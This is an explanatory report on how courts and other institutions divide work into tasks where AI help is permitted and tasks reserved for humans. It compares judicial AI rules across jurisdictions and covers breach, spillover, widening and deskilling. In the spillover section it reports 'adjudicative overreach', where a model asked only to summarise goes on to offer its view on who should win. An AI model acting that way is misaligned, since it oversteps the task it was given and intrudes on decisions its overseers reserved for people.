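# Dividing professional work into tasks where AI help is permitted and tasks where it is prohibited

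## What a task-level boundary is and how it can fail

A task-level boundary is a rule that permits AI help for some steps of a piece of work and prohibits it for others. For example, a court may let its judges use AI to polish their prose but not to weigh evidence. Hospitals, scientific conferences and public agencies are increasingly adopting similar rules. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, which is trained on text and can read, summarise, answer questions and write.

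### A judge's workflow

A judge might decide a small building dispute on paper, without a hearing. A homeowner refuses to pay a builder's last invoice because the new roof leaks. The builder blames a storm in April. The file holds the contract, letters, photographs, a surveyor's report and two witness statements. The judge finds the law on defective building work, summarises the file, assesses the evidence on whether the roof leaked before the storm, decides who wins and how much is owed, drafts the reasons, and polishes the draft.

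Judges move back and forth between these six steps, and a judge who cannot write a convincing reason for a result may change it. The work can also be divided differently. *JUSTICE* (2026), which describes a system for generating judgments automatically, uses three steps: search, preliminary judgment and writing. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of LLMs on court work, uses four tasks: summarising earlier decisions, picking out relevant precedents, extracting the legal issues and analysing evidence.

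How finely a rule divides the work matters a good deal for evidence. *TriBench-Ko* defines analysing evidence as describing each document and linking it to the claim that a party wants it to prove. Deciding whether the document proves the claim is a separate task, so a court that reserves "evidence" for humans has to specify whether it means both tasks. A court could also overlook work on evidence altogether when it divides up tasks. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that IRAC, the issue-rule-application-conclusion scheme, has no step for identifying the evidence and the facts, although evaluating evidence is as central to judging as interpreting the law.

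Suppose this judge's court permits AI for finding the law, summarising the file and polishing, and reserves the other three steps. A permitted task is a step where the rule allows AI help, such as summarising the file. A reserved task is a step that a human must do without AI help, such as working out when the roof began to leak. Drafting could be permitted or reserved. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reports that an advisory committee of the New York courts would let a judge delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. Quebec's courts excluded reasoning, the assessment of evidence and deliberation, as CFJC Today reported in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

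A general aim is too vague to serve as a boundary. In October 2026 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for England and Wales, committed the courts to AI that will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". A judge working on the roof file would still need to know which steps count as support. The Superior Court of Quebec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* comes closer by limiting a pilot project to "certain previously identified tasks".

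### Other ways to limit AI

A total ban removes AI from all six steps. It is also easier to enforce, because any trace of AI in the judge's work proves a violation, whereas under a task-level boundary the same trace may come from permitted polishing. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) makes this point about academic publishing, where what matters is whether the AI use was allowed, not whether AI was used at all.

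A court can instead limit AI by type of case. It might allow AI at every step in claims below a certain sum and prohibit it entirely in child custody disputes. Under that rule, the judge in the roof case could ask an LLM which witness to believe if the invoice was below the limit.

Lists of approved tools are also common, and people easily mistake them for rules about tasks, even though the same approved chatbot can edit a paragraph or propose a verdict. Williams notes that approval of an AI product by the New York court system's technology division means that the product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

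Another rule requires a human to sign the result and answer for it. The notice that introduced the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) guidance stresses judges' "personal responsibility" for everything produced in their name. On its own, a signature rule leaves all six steps open to AI, and its value depends on what the judge knows when signing. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, uses economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that the person who signs must also be able to see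 the relevant uncertainty and have an effective chance to alter, limit or refuse the action.

Williams adds that a judge can check an invented precedent against a legal database, but nothing in a draft indicates that a precedent has been left out. To find the missing precedent, the judge has to redo the search that the tool was supposed to save.

Institutions can combine these rules, and they can also regulate the order of work. A second reader is a person or program whose opinion the first reader sees only after forming their own. If the judge writes down a finding about the leak before reading an LLM's assessment of the same evidence, the LLM is a second reader. Strictly speaking, this is still AI help on a reserved task, so a court that wants to allow it has to write an exception into its rule.

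### The four stages of automation

Research on automation offers a more general way to describe such divisions of labour. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The judge's steps correspond to these functions roughly as follows.

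| Step | Stage of automation | Rule in the example court |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the law | Acquiring information | Permitted |
| Summarising the file | Analysing information, with some acquiring, since a summary filters what the judge reads | Permitted |
| Assessing evidence | Analysing information | Reserved |
| Deciding | Selecting an action | Reserved |
| Drafting reasons | Carrying out the action, with some selecting where the judge is still choosing between arguments | Reserved |
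| Polishing | Carrying out the action | Permitted |

The example court's boundary separates tasks within the same stage of work. Summarising the file and assessing the evidence both belong mainly to analysis, but AI may do only the first. Drafting and polishing are split in the same way. A judge can therefore cross the boundary with a very small change to a request. Asking AI to "summarise the surveyor's report" is permitted, but adding "and note its weak points" arguably makes the request prohibited.

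Parasuraman and colleagues place the automation of each stage on a continuum from fully manual to fully automatic. At the deciding step, software might list the orders the judge could issue, recommend one of them, or issue an order unless the judge objects. The degree of automation is how much of a task a machine does, counting both how late in the task it acts and how much it does at each stage. An LLM that retrieves precedents and recommends judgment for the homeowner has a higher degree of automation than one that only retrieves precedents. Some tools can't be ranked this way, such as one that writes the entire summary and another that leaves the summary to the judge but hints at the outcome. A task-level boundary avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for each step, with a limit of zero for reserved tasks.

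### Breach

A breach occurs when a professional uses AI for a reserved task. The judge in the roof case commits one by asking an LLM which of the two witnesses sounds more truthful.

Detecting a breach requires evidence of what someone did, which is hard to get for steps that happen in a judge's head. A judge who reads an LLM's answer and closes the window leaves no trace of it in the judgment. Software that detects AI-written text can help only where the task reserved for people produces text, and even then it has to distinguish permitted uses of AI from prohibited ones. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* considers a venue that lets peer reviewers use AI to correct their grammar but not to draft the review. A detector for that venue has to look specifically for signs of drafting, and its developers have to measure how many offenders it catches at a fixed rate of false accusations.

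Surveys can cover steps that produce no text. In the questionnaire from *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), on AI use in freelance work, workers read a client's AI policy, explain how they interpret it, and then say how they might use AI under it "in reality". Asking both questions separates workers who misread the policy from those who understand it and expect to ignore it, while a survey of usage alone would mix the two groups. The answers about AI use still only describe what workers intend to do.

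Records of actual use show more directly what people do. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes recording, as it happens, what users hand to the AI, what they inspect, and when they take back control. It also suggests that time pressure may make users more likely to delegate or less thorough in their checks, which is a reason to record workload as well. However, a court's logs cover only the court's own tools, so they would miss a judge's use of a chatbot on a private phone.

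### Spillover

Even when a judge follows the rule exactly, AI can shape their assessment of the evidence. Spillover occurs when AI help on a permitted task changes the judgement made in a reserved task. For example, if the LLM's summary opens with the surveyor's criticism of the roof tiles, the judge may give the storm less weight than they would have after reading the full file.

Spillover can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Suppose the summary dates the homeowner's first complaint to May, but the letter in the file is dated March. A judge who copies the date without opening the letter will conclude that nobody complained before the April storm, and the builder may win as a result.

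Spillover can also happen when no single statement in the summary is false. Hill uses the term "qualification attrition" for the loss of assumptions, doubts and conditions as a document passes through successive summaries. The surveyor might write that poor fitting probably caused the leak, provided that the storm had not already lifted the tiles. A summary could naturally shorten this to "The surveyor blames poor fitting", which leaves out the condition the case depends on. Hill developed the idea for company executives and notes that the mechanism predates AI; a law clerk's memo can also leave out important conditions.

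The tool may also go beyond the request. *TriBench-Ko* includes a category of error called "adjudicative overreach", in which a model moves from assisting the judge with facts, law or evidence to making a determination that belongs to the judge. For example, if a judge asks for a summary and it ends with a remark that the homeowner's claim appears well founded, the judge has read the tool's view on a reserved task without asking for it.

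Researchers cannot detect this spillover from usage logs, which would record full compliance. They also cannot observe what the same judge would have found without the summary. They therefore need to assign judges at random to read the same file with or without an AI summary, then compare their findings on the evidence. They can also plant a known error in the summary, such as the wrong month, and count how many judges make findings that rely on it.

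### Widening

Boundaries can also widen, when an institution or its users extend a tool, openly or by habit, beyond the tasks or cases first allowed. A court might buy a tool to summarise small claims cases and find three years later that judges are using it in custody cases, or it might announce that the tool will also suggest outcomes.

The established concept nearest to widening is function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Widening is broader because it includes changes that an institution announces and debates, and the term does not imply wrongdoing. Hill, for example, thinks the scope of delegation should change as evidence about a tool's performance comes in. For Hill, the failure occurs when permission for a bounded use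 silently becomes authority for a broader one, as when people start to treat a summarising system as an independent check on the facts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures in people's dealings with AI agents, describes a similar failure called "overextension of delegated authority", in which the user grants nothing new but the original grant comes to apply for longer, or to more activities, than the user intended.

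Widening by habit overlaps with breach. A judge who uses the summarising tool to compare witnesses commits a breach, but once most of the court does so and nobody objects, the limit itself has moved. Evidence of widening must be dated. Successive versions of a rule, purchase contracts, regulators' approvals and release notes can document open widening. Widening by habit shows up only in records of use over months or years, which researchers must compare with the original permission.

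Boundary erosion is the weakening of a boundary over time, whether by breach, spillover or widening. A court's boundary is eroding if two judges consult an LLM about witnesses in the first year and twenty do in the third.

### Deskilling

The last kind of failure, deskilling, can occur even if the boundary stays where the court drew it. Deskilling is the loss of a professional ability because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. A judge who used to notice when two witness statements contradicted each other may no longer do so after five years of AI summaries.

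Deskilling defeats a task-level boundary only when people lose a skill that the rule relies on. A judge who forgets how to search a printed law digest has not lost such a skill, but a judge might lose one if a permitted task was also training for a reserved task. For example, reading a whole file to summarise it is slow, but it may also be how judges learn to spot a missing letter or an odd date. If an LLM does that reading, the rule still requires a human to assess the evidence, but that human may have become worse at it. Newly appointed judges may never acquire the skill at all, and a study that looks only for decline in experienced judges would miss this.

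To detect deskilling, researchers have to test people on the reserved task with the AI switched off, before and after a long period of use, and compare them with similar people who did not use it. Without the comparison group, they could mistake the effects of age or a heavier caseload for the effects of the tool. Testing without AI also separates deskilling from spillover. If the judge's assessments improve as soon as the summaries are removed, the summaries were distorting them. A judge whose assessments stay poor has lost the skill, and removing the tool will not be enough to restore it.

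## Where institutions have drawn the line

The court in the roof dispute let its judge polish a draft with AI. Real courts are often stricter about polishing. Quebec's courts, for example, advise judges not to put a draft judgment into an AI tool at all. Real courts are also sometimes looser about evidence, and India's draft regulations would let a judge take an AI system's advice on sentencing. All these courts leave the final decision to a human, but they differ on how much help that human may have in reaching it.

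### Reserved functions

England and Wales has two documents on AI for its judges. The newer one, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's position statement of 9 October 2026, guides the senior judges and officials who adopt and test tools. According to the Scottish Legal News report *England*, the statement prohibits AI from deciding the outcome of a case and from displacing judges' reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The responsible judge must verify and approve any AI-generated material. Judges may use only approved tools for judicial purposes, and a steering group must first assess any new product or use.

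Much depends on what "displacing" means. Suppose the judge in the roof case asks an approved tool to list contradictions between the two witness statements, then decides alone whom to believe. The tool has helped assess the evidence, but it is hard to say that it displaced the judge's assessment. The English pilots have already tested AI for analysing documents, summarising, transcribing, redacting and building chronologies. In the roof case, analysing the surveyor's report is a large part of assessing the evidence.

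The older document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), addresses individual judges and their staff. It lists summarising, preparing presentations and administrative work as potentially useful applications of AI. It recommends against using AI to find new information that the judge cannot verify, and against using it for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason applies to the tools of October 2025 and would not apply to a better tool. The limits in the position statement depend on who is responsible for a decision, so they will still apply when models improve, though they may come under pressure. In May 2026 the Master of the Rolls, the senior judge for civil cases, predicted that lawyers and judges would use AI in every aspect of their work (Courts and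 Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026).

Quebec's guidelines are more restrictive. The chief judges of its appeal, superior, provincial and municipal courts signed them on 31 August 2026, some months after a newspaper reported a judgment that cited non-existent cases. Under the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, judges should not use generative AI for substantive legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome, or drafting the analysis or orders in a decision. This applies to any use of AI for these tasks, even if the judge makes the final decision. Using AI to list contradictions between witnesses would therefore go against the guidelines in Montreal but might be acceptable in London.

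Quebec's guidelines have less force than their wording suggests. The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec called them recommendations when announcing them in *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), and they carry no penalties. Their text switches between uses that are "not recommended" and uses that "must not" happen.

The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) lists "absolute and non-derogable" prohibitions, but several of them are qualified. No court may reach a judgment or a finding of fact through algorithmic decision-making "alone or solely" on the basis of AI output. No AI system may adjudicate or sentence without mandatory human review, and judges must treat its output on those questions as advisory. An AI opinion on who should win therefore appears permissible, but another regulation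 bars courts from using AI to predict the outcome of disputes, so the difference between recommending an outcome and predicting one will need to be explained.

The Indian draft also prohibits "risk scoring" for any purpose, including bail, reoffending and the credibility of witnesses. However, its definition of a risk score covers only estimates of future behaviour, and whether the homeowner told the truth about a leak in March is a question about the past. Because the draft explicitly mentions credibility, it probably still prohibits numerical credibility scores, but a paragraph of advice on which witness sounds more reliable may not count as a score.

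Similar qualifications appear in other countries' rules. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* quotes South Korean guidelines against judges relying "exclusively" on AI to find facts, and a South Carolina policy that prohibits drafting orders with AI "without direct human oversight and approval". Rules worded like this reserve very little work for humans and mostly require a human to sign the result.

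Unlike the English guidance and the Quebec guidelines, the Indian draft explicitly limits courts to using an AI system for its approved purpose. Any further use needs a separate approval with written reasons. But the draft also creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI, and anyone who restricts a tool must justify the restriction in writing.

The Indian Supreme Court's committee took comments on the draft until 15 July 2026, and the Hindi news outlet Jagran still described the rules as a draft on 24 November 2026. Even a final version would take effect at different times, because the chief justice of each high court would choose the date for the courts below it. Kerala already has its own policy. The Victorian Law Reform Commission notes that Kerala's high court prohibits AI for decision-making or legal reasoning, and Jagran reports that the court has also made an AI tool compulsory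 for recording witness testimony.

### Polishing and witness statements

Some rules allow AI for certain documents and prohibit it for others. Quebec's guidelines let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, except draft judgments. CFJC Today's report on the guidelines omitted this exception. In Quebec, the judge in the roof case could use AI to polish a speech to law students but not the reasons for the decision.

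Confidentiality explains part of the exclusion. The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec also advise judges not to give an AI tool any draft judgment or notes on a pending case, and point out that no court yet has its own secure tool. A secure tool would protect confidentiality, but rewording could still change the reasoning. If AI shortens "the leak probably began before the storm" to "the leak began before the storm", the judge has made a firmer finding than intended.

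In guidelines issued in November 2024, the Supreme Court of New South Wales told judges not to use generative AI to formulate reasons, to analyse evidence in preparation for them, or to edit or proofread a draft judgment. Practice note SC Gen 23, which has applied to lawyers and parties since 3 February 2025, prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements or character references, or to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each affidavit must state that AI did not generate its content. Experts need the court's permission to use AI to draft a report. The note lets lawyers use AI for chronologies, document summaries and written submissions, provided they check the results.

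This split makes sense because a written submission is an argument, which is better when it is clearer, while a witness statement is useful as a record of what a particular person remembers, including their doubts. If the homeowner writes "I think there was water on the landing around Easter" and AI changes this to "I observed water ingress at Easter", the court loses information about how sure the homeowner was.

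In early 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, consulted on a rule under which lawyers would declare that AI had not generated the content of a witness statement prepared for trial. The consultation did not itself change the rules of court.

### Tasks before and after a human's judgement

Quebec's guidelines also regulate the order of work. A judge may have AI build a chronology, but only from facts the judge has already identified. An annex contains an optional checklist with no normative force. Judges can use it to check, among other things, whether they formulated their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as a starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. This approach resembles the second-reader arrangement, except that judges still may not use the tool for reserved tasks.

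The European Union's AI Act uses order in a different way. It does not divide a judge's work into permitted and prohibited steps. Instead it places duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. These include systems meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to facts. Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk class if it is meant to do one of four things:

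- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents;
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a human properly reviews the result;
- perform a task preparatory to an assessment.

The exemptions therefore cover work done both before and after the human makes a judgement. Improving the language of a finished judgment seems to fit the second exemption, yet the courts in Quebec and New South Wales prohibit using AI for this task. The Act treats it as low risk because the human has finished thinking, whereas the two courts evidently do not regard a draft judgment as finished.

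Recital 61, which helps to interpret the Act but creates no duties, adds that the high-risk class should not cover purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. Its examples include anonymising decisions and communication between staff, but not summarising a case file.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and these high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as those in courts.

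### Legal effect

All four exemptions in Article 6(3) require that the system not pose a significant risk of harm, including by "materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider assesses the risk before selling the system, based on its intended purpose. A company can honestly intend its system's summaries as preparation, but judges at a court that buys the system may then read little else.

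European data protection law draws the line by how far a decision relies on automation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent. A business might try to stay outside the article by describing its system's output as only an input to somebody else's decision.

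SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for how likely a person was to meet payments, and a lender then refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender usually could not explain the score, and the agency, which could, would not count as having made a decision.

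The judgment concerned a probability score, and it is uncertain whether it would extend to a written summary. But it establishes that an earlier step can count as the decision if the human who formally decides relies on it heavily enough. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

Quebec's guidelines similarly bar judges from using AI if the "effect or purpose" is to determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or their relevance, or formulate reasons. Judges know their purpose before they type a request, but they are much less able to know the effect, because spillover can change a finding without their noticing.

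Most of the rules combine several criteria:

| Rule | Function | Order of work | Type of document | Legal effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, position statement | AI may not displace reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion | Judge reviews AI material before using it | No main limit | AI may not determine outcomes | Published October 2026 |
| England and Wales, guidance to judges | Summarising useful; legal analysis not recommended | No set order, but the judge must read the originals | No main limit | No separate test | Latest version October 2025 |
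| Quebec guidelines | Reasoning, facts, credibility and drafting reasons reserved | Judge identifies facts before AI builds a chronology | Draft judgments excluded from polishing | No use with the effect or purpose of determining the outcome | Recommendations of August 2026 |
| India, draft regulations | Research and summaries permitted with approval; risk scores prohibited | Judge evaluates AI advice independently | AI output offered as evidence needs disclosure | No outcome reached solely through AI | Draft in November 2026 |
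| New South Wales | Judges may not use AI for reasons or analysis of evidence | No main limit | Affidavits, witness statements and draft judgments protected | No separate test | Practice note in force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Narrow procedural tasks exempt from high-risk duties | Preparation and improvement of finished work exempt | No main limit | No exemption if the system materially influences the outcome | Duties originally due August 2026; Commission proposed delay in 2025 |
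| GDPR, Article 22 | Covers automated decisions of any kind | An earlier score can count as the decision | No main limit | Legal or similarly significant effect on a person | Applies since 2018 |

### The dispute over summaries

Summarising is hard to classify under any of these rules because it looks like clerical work but involves constant choices about what matters. England's judiciary has long been relaxed about it. Legal Futures' *Generative AI could be useful “secondary tool”, judges told* reported that an earlier version of the guidance listed summarising large bodies of text as a potential use. India's draft permits it with prior approval and supervision. New South Wales lets lawyers use AI to summarise documents, but its ban on using AI to analyse evidence leaves judges little room to use it to summarise evidence in cases they must decide. Outside the courts, the machine-learning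 conference ICML had two policies for its reviewers in 2026, one prohibiting LLM use and the other letting reviewers use LLMs to help them understand a paper.

In their guidelines, Quebec's courts tried to divide summarising into "descriptive selection", which means reporting who said or wrote what, and in what order, and "normative selection", which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. AI may help only with descriptive selection, and the judge must check the result against the source.

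The distinction is hard to apply to an ordinary summary. A tool that reduces the surveyor's twenty-page report to one page leaves out most of it, perhaps including the proviso about the storm. Every remaining sentence may match the source, but the tool has still chosen what was relevant. Quebec's test works better for a narrow request, such as a list of every date on which the homeowner complained, because the judge has already decided what is relevant.

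Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies legal design, called the distinction unworkable in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) and objected that it ignores AI's strength in pointing out inconsistencies. The courts deliberately accepted this drawback. Their checklist advises against asking AI to evaluate consistency, which is part of judging whether a witness is credible.

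Shniger's other complaint is harder to answer. The guidelines say judges should not give a tool their notes on a pending case, confidential information, or parties' documents that they have not checked for hidden instructions. They also advise against submitting hearing recordings until the courts have evaluated a tool for them, and acknowledge that the confidentiality rules cover almost all material connected with a judge's deliberations. A judge could therefore be allowed to summarise testimony with AI but have almost no testimony that can be put into the tool.

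In England, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance allows judges to use AI summaries but states that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." A judge who does so will probably find any proviso the summary omitted, and can still use the summary to navigate a large file or refresh their memory. But this duty removes much of the time saving, and the guidance doesn't specify whether to read the summary or the file first. A judge who starts with the summary may read the file looking for confirmation of it.

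The English rule is easier to understand than Quebec's, but it depends more on judges' diligence, and judges with too many files have the strongest reason to skip the reading. A court could combine the two rules by requiring judges to read the file first and then allowing only narrow requests with page references, but this would lose most of the time that summaries save.

### What the texts leave out

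Written rules are good evidence of what an institution wants to reserve for people, but they don't reliably show what its members do. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several of the court's judges were already using AI tools on their own, without oversight, in 2024. The court responded with a pilot in which 22 volunteer judges used nine specialised tools for 98 days, from December 2025 to March 2026. Each tool had a defined job, such as revising text or searching the Civil Code, and the court did not allow any of them to draft judgments or interpret the law.

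Even in this supervised group, the judges found unplanned uses, including transcribing handwritten notes and generating summary tables with references, although the Superior Court of Quebec's governance framework had limited the pilot to tasks identified in advance. The court presented the new uses as welcome discoveries, and they may well have been harmless, but someone who read only the framework would not have known about them. The writing assistant accounted for 479 of the 893 sessions. The published summary does not break these down by type of text, so readers cannot tell how much revision the later exclusion of draft judgments would rule out.

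Nineteen of the 22 judges answered the final survey, and none reported that AI had influenced a judicial decision, though a survey of this kind cannot rule out such influence. Partway through the pilot, an update to the Microsoft platform changed how the tools behaved, which no list of tasks could have anticipated. The rules stayed the same, but the team had to retest all the tools.

The rules may also fail to cover the person who does the work. A judge who never uses a chatbot may still work from a clerk's memo that a chatbot wrote. England's guidance covers clerks and judicial assistants, but Quebec's joint guidelines are about use by judges. *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI* reports that only three courts told Canadian Lawyer they had rules on law clerks' use of generative AI.

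Strict rules could make it harder to see how people actually use AI. India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, argued in November 2026 that a ban would drive AI use underground, where institutions could do little to guide or examine it, according to Hindustan Times' *Ban on AI neither practicable nor wise, says CJI Surya Kant* (2026). Quebec's experience only partly supports this. Judges there used AI privately before the court had set up a supervised alternative, which shows that there was demand for AI but not that a ban would have failed to reduce it.

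## Arguments about where the line should go

Quebec and England appear to differ on whether a judge may ask AI to list contradictions between two witnesses. People have proposed six criteria for choosing between such rules. An institution could give each task to whichever does it better, a person or AI. It could reserve decisions for people and let AI do the preparation, or permit AI wherever its output takes less work to check than the task takes to do. It could also reserve tasks for people because only a person can legitimately perform them, because doing them keeps people skilled, or because mistakes would be grave or irreversible.

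### Giving each task to whoever does it better

The oldest of these principles comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control in the United States, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report compared people with the machines of the day in what engineers still call the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces its eleven entries. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, repetitive work, brief storage, deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once. A designer who took the list literally would automate everything on the machine's side and leave the rest to people.

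In the roof case, this means comparing the judge with the tool at each step. If the tool finds the relevant law more reliably, it should do the search. The judge would continue to assess witnesses for as long as judges do it better.

Such comparisons go out of date. The 1951 report cautioned that nobody could foresee what machines would later do, and computers long ago overtook people at storing large amounts of information. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a simple theory that captures the main pattern in automation, which is that people automate a function when a machine performs it better. But they use it to explain choices engineers have already made, not to guide new ones, so their defence is of limited use to a court drafting a rule.

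A deeper objection is that handing over one task changes the others. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that dividing work by "who does what" fails because automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) For example, a judge who receives an AI summary of a case file reads the file with the summary in mind and has to decide how far to trust it.

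The new work can be hard to predict. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung machines. Before each operation, technicians had to label the channels, zero the sensors and open a particular window so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Staff called this the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up every time. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Removing the easy parts of a job can also make the remaining parts more difficult.

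Dekker and Woods prefer to ask how people and machines can work together. A court still has to divide the work, because it must tell its judges what they may use. But it need not assume that assessing evidence after reading a summary is the same task as assessing it after reading the file. A fair comparison would test judges with the summary in front of them.

### Why "AI cannot do this" is a poor basis

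Some rules, such as England's 2025 advice on legal analysis, apply a cruder version of the same principle by reserving tasks for people because AI supposedly can't do them.

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 LLMs on planning questions at five levels of difficulty, from remembering facts to evaluating options. The models were more reliable at analysis than at recalling facts or making judgements that had to integrate several considerations, which is evidence against assuming that AI is safe for facts and weak at analysis. The paper recommends AI for literature reviews and preliminary policy analysis, but wants people to interpret local regulations and resolve conflicts between values. It also suggests that the models' limits may be structural, though a test of existing models cannot establish that future ones will share them.

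Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people can respond to a situation in ways that no set of rules captures. If anyone could codify this ability, they argue, developers would probably have built it into their systems. But modern AI systems learn from examples, so they may acquire an ability that nobody knows how to write down.

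Two experiments on judging show how quickly claims about AI's incapacity can fail. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. Precedent favoured either upholding or reversing the conviction, and the defendant was either remorseful or defiant. The defendant's attitude should not have affected the legal question, but the judges tended to favour the remorseful defendant and showed no significant tendency to follow precedent. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, much like law students who had taken the same test. When precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time.

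The second experiment, in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary case. It repeated a study in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a car accident. The passenger's pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Judges told they sat in Wyoming had to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Those told they sat in South Dakota had to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived.

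In 52% of cases, the judges reached the answer that the experimenters considered correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each did so in all 200 runs. GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in only 50%, because it applied the law of the parties' home state every time, even in Wyoming. A court that had reserved this task for humans because of GPT-4.1's mistakes would have lost its reason for doing so within months.

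These results don't prove that the models are better judges. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard permits only one answer, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be legitimate discretion. The judges also applied the Kansas cap in only 31% of cases, when the law seemed to require it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unfair to a badly injured person. They took part in 2017 and 2018, before the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019.

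In the war-crimes paper, Posner and Saran argue, less convincingly, that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decided like students, and few people think students judge better than professionals. But this assumes the professionals were right in this case, which is the point in dispute. Students may well be better at ignoring a defendant's remorse when it has no legal relevance.

There are reasons to reserve some decisions for human judges even if they are no more accurate than AI. A judge can refuse to apply a rule where it would produce an injustice, and can be held to account for refusing. Judges also differ from one another, whereas a popular model with a mistaken view of the law could repeat the mistake in every court that uses it, just as GPT-4.1 repeated its mistake across runs. But the freedom to depart from a rule also lets judges favour a defendant they like, so it is an argument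 for human judges who give reasons and face appeals. Posner and Saran themselves suggest that AI might resolve low-stakes disputes where the rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results and keeping final control.

### Reserving the decision but not the preparation

Many institutions let AI prepare a decision that a human then makes. This saves time on search, sorting and drafting while keeping authority over the decision with someone who can be held accountable for it. The argument for this division doesn't depend on AI staying weak, and laboratory experiments on automation give it some support.

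It also matches what many professionals say they want. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 448 software developers at Microsoft and sorted their answers by how much autonomy they would give AI, distinguishing work that a developer must approve from work that goes ahead unless a developer stops it. Most developers accepted AI producing work under their oversight, but they were more willing to let it make decisions when a task was mentally demanding. This is a problem for courts because weighing contradictory evidence is demanding, and tired judges may most want to give AI the step that a rule reserves for them.

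The main objection is that selecting facts is already part of judging, as the surveyor's missing proviso about the storm shows. Hill argues that details like this can be lost even when everyone does their part competently. This leaves what Hill calls a "formation–authorisation gap" between the grounds a sound decision needs and the grounds available to the person who authorises it.

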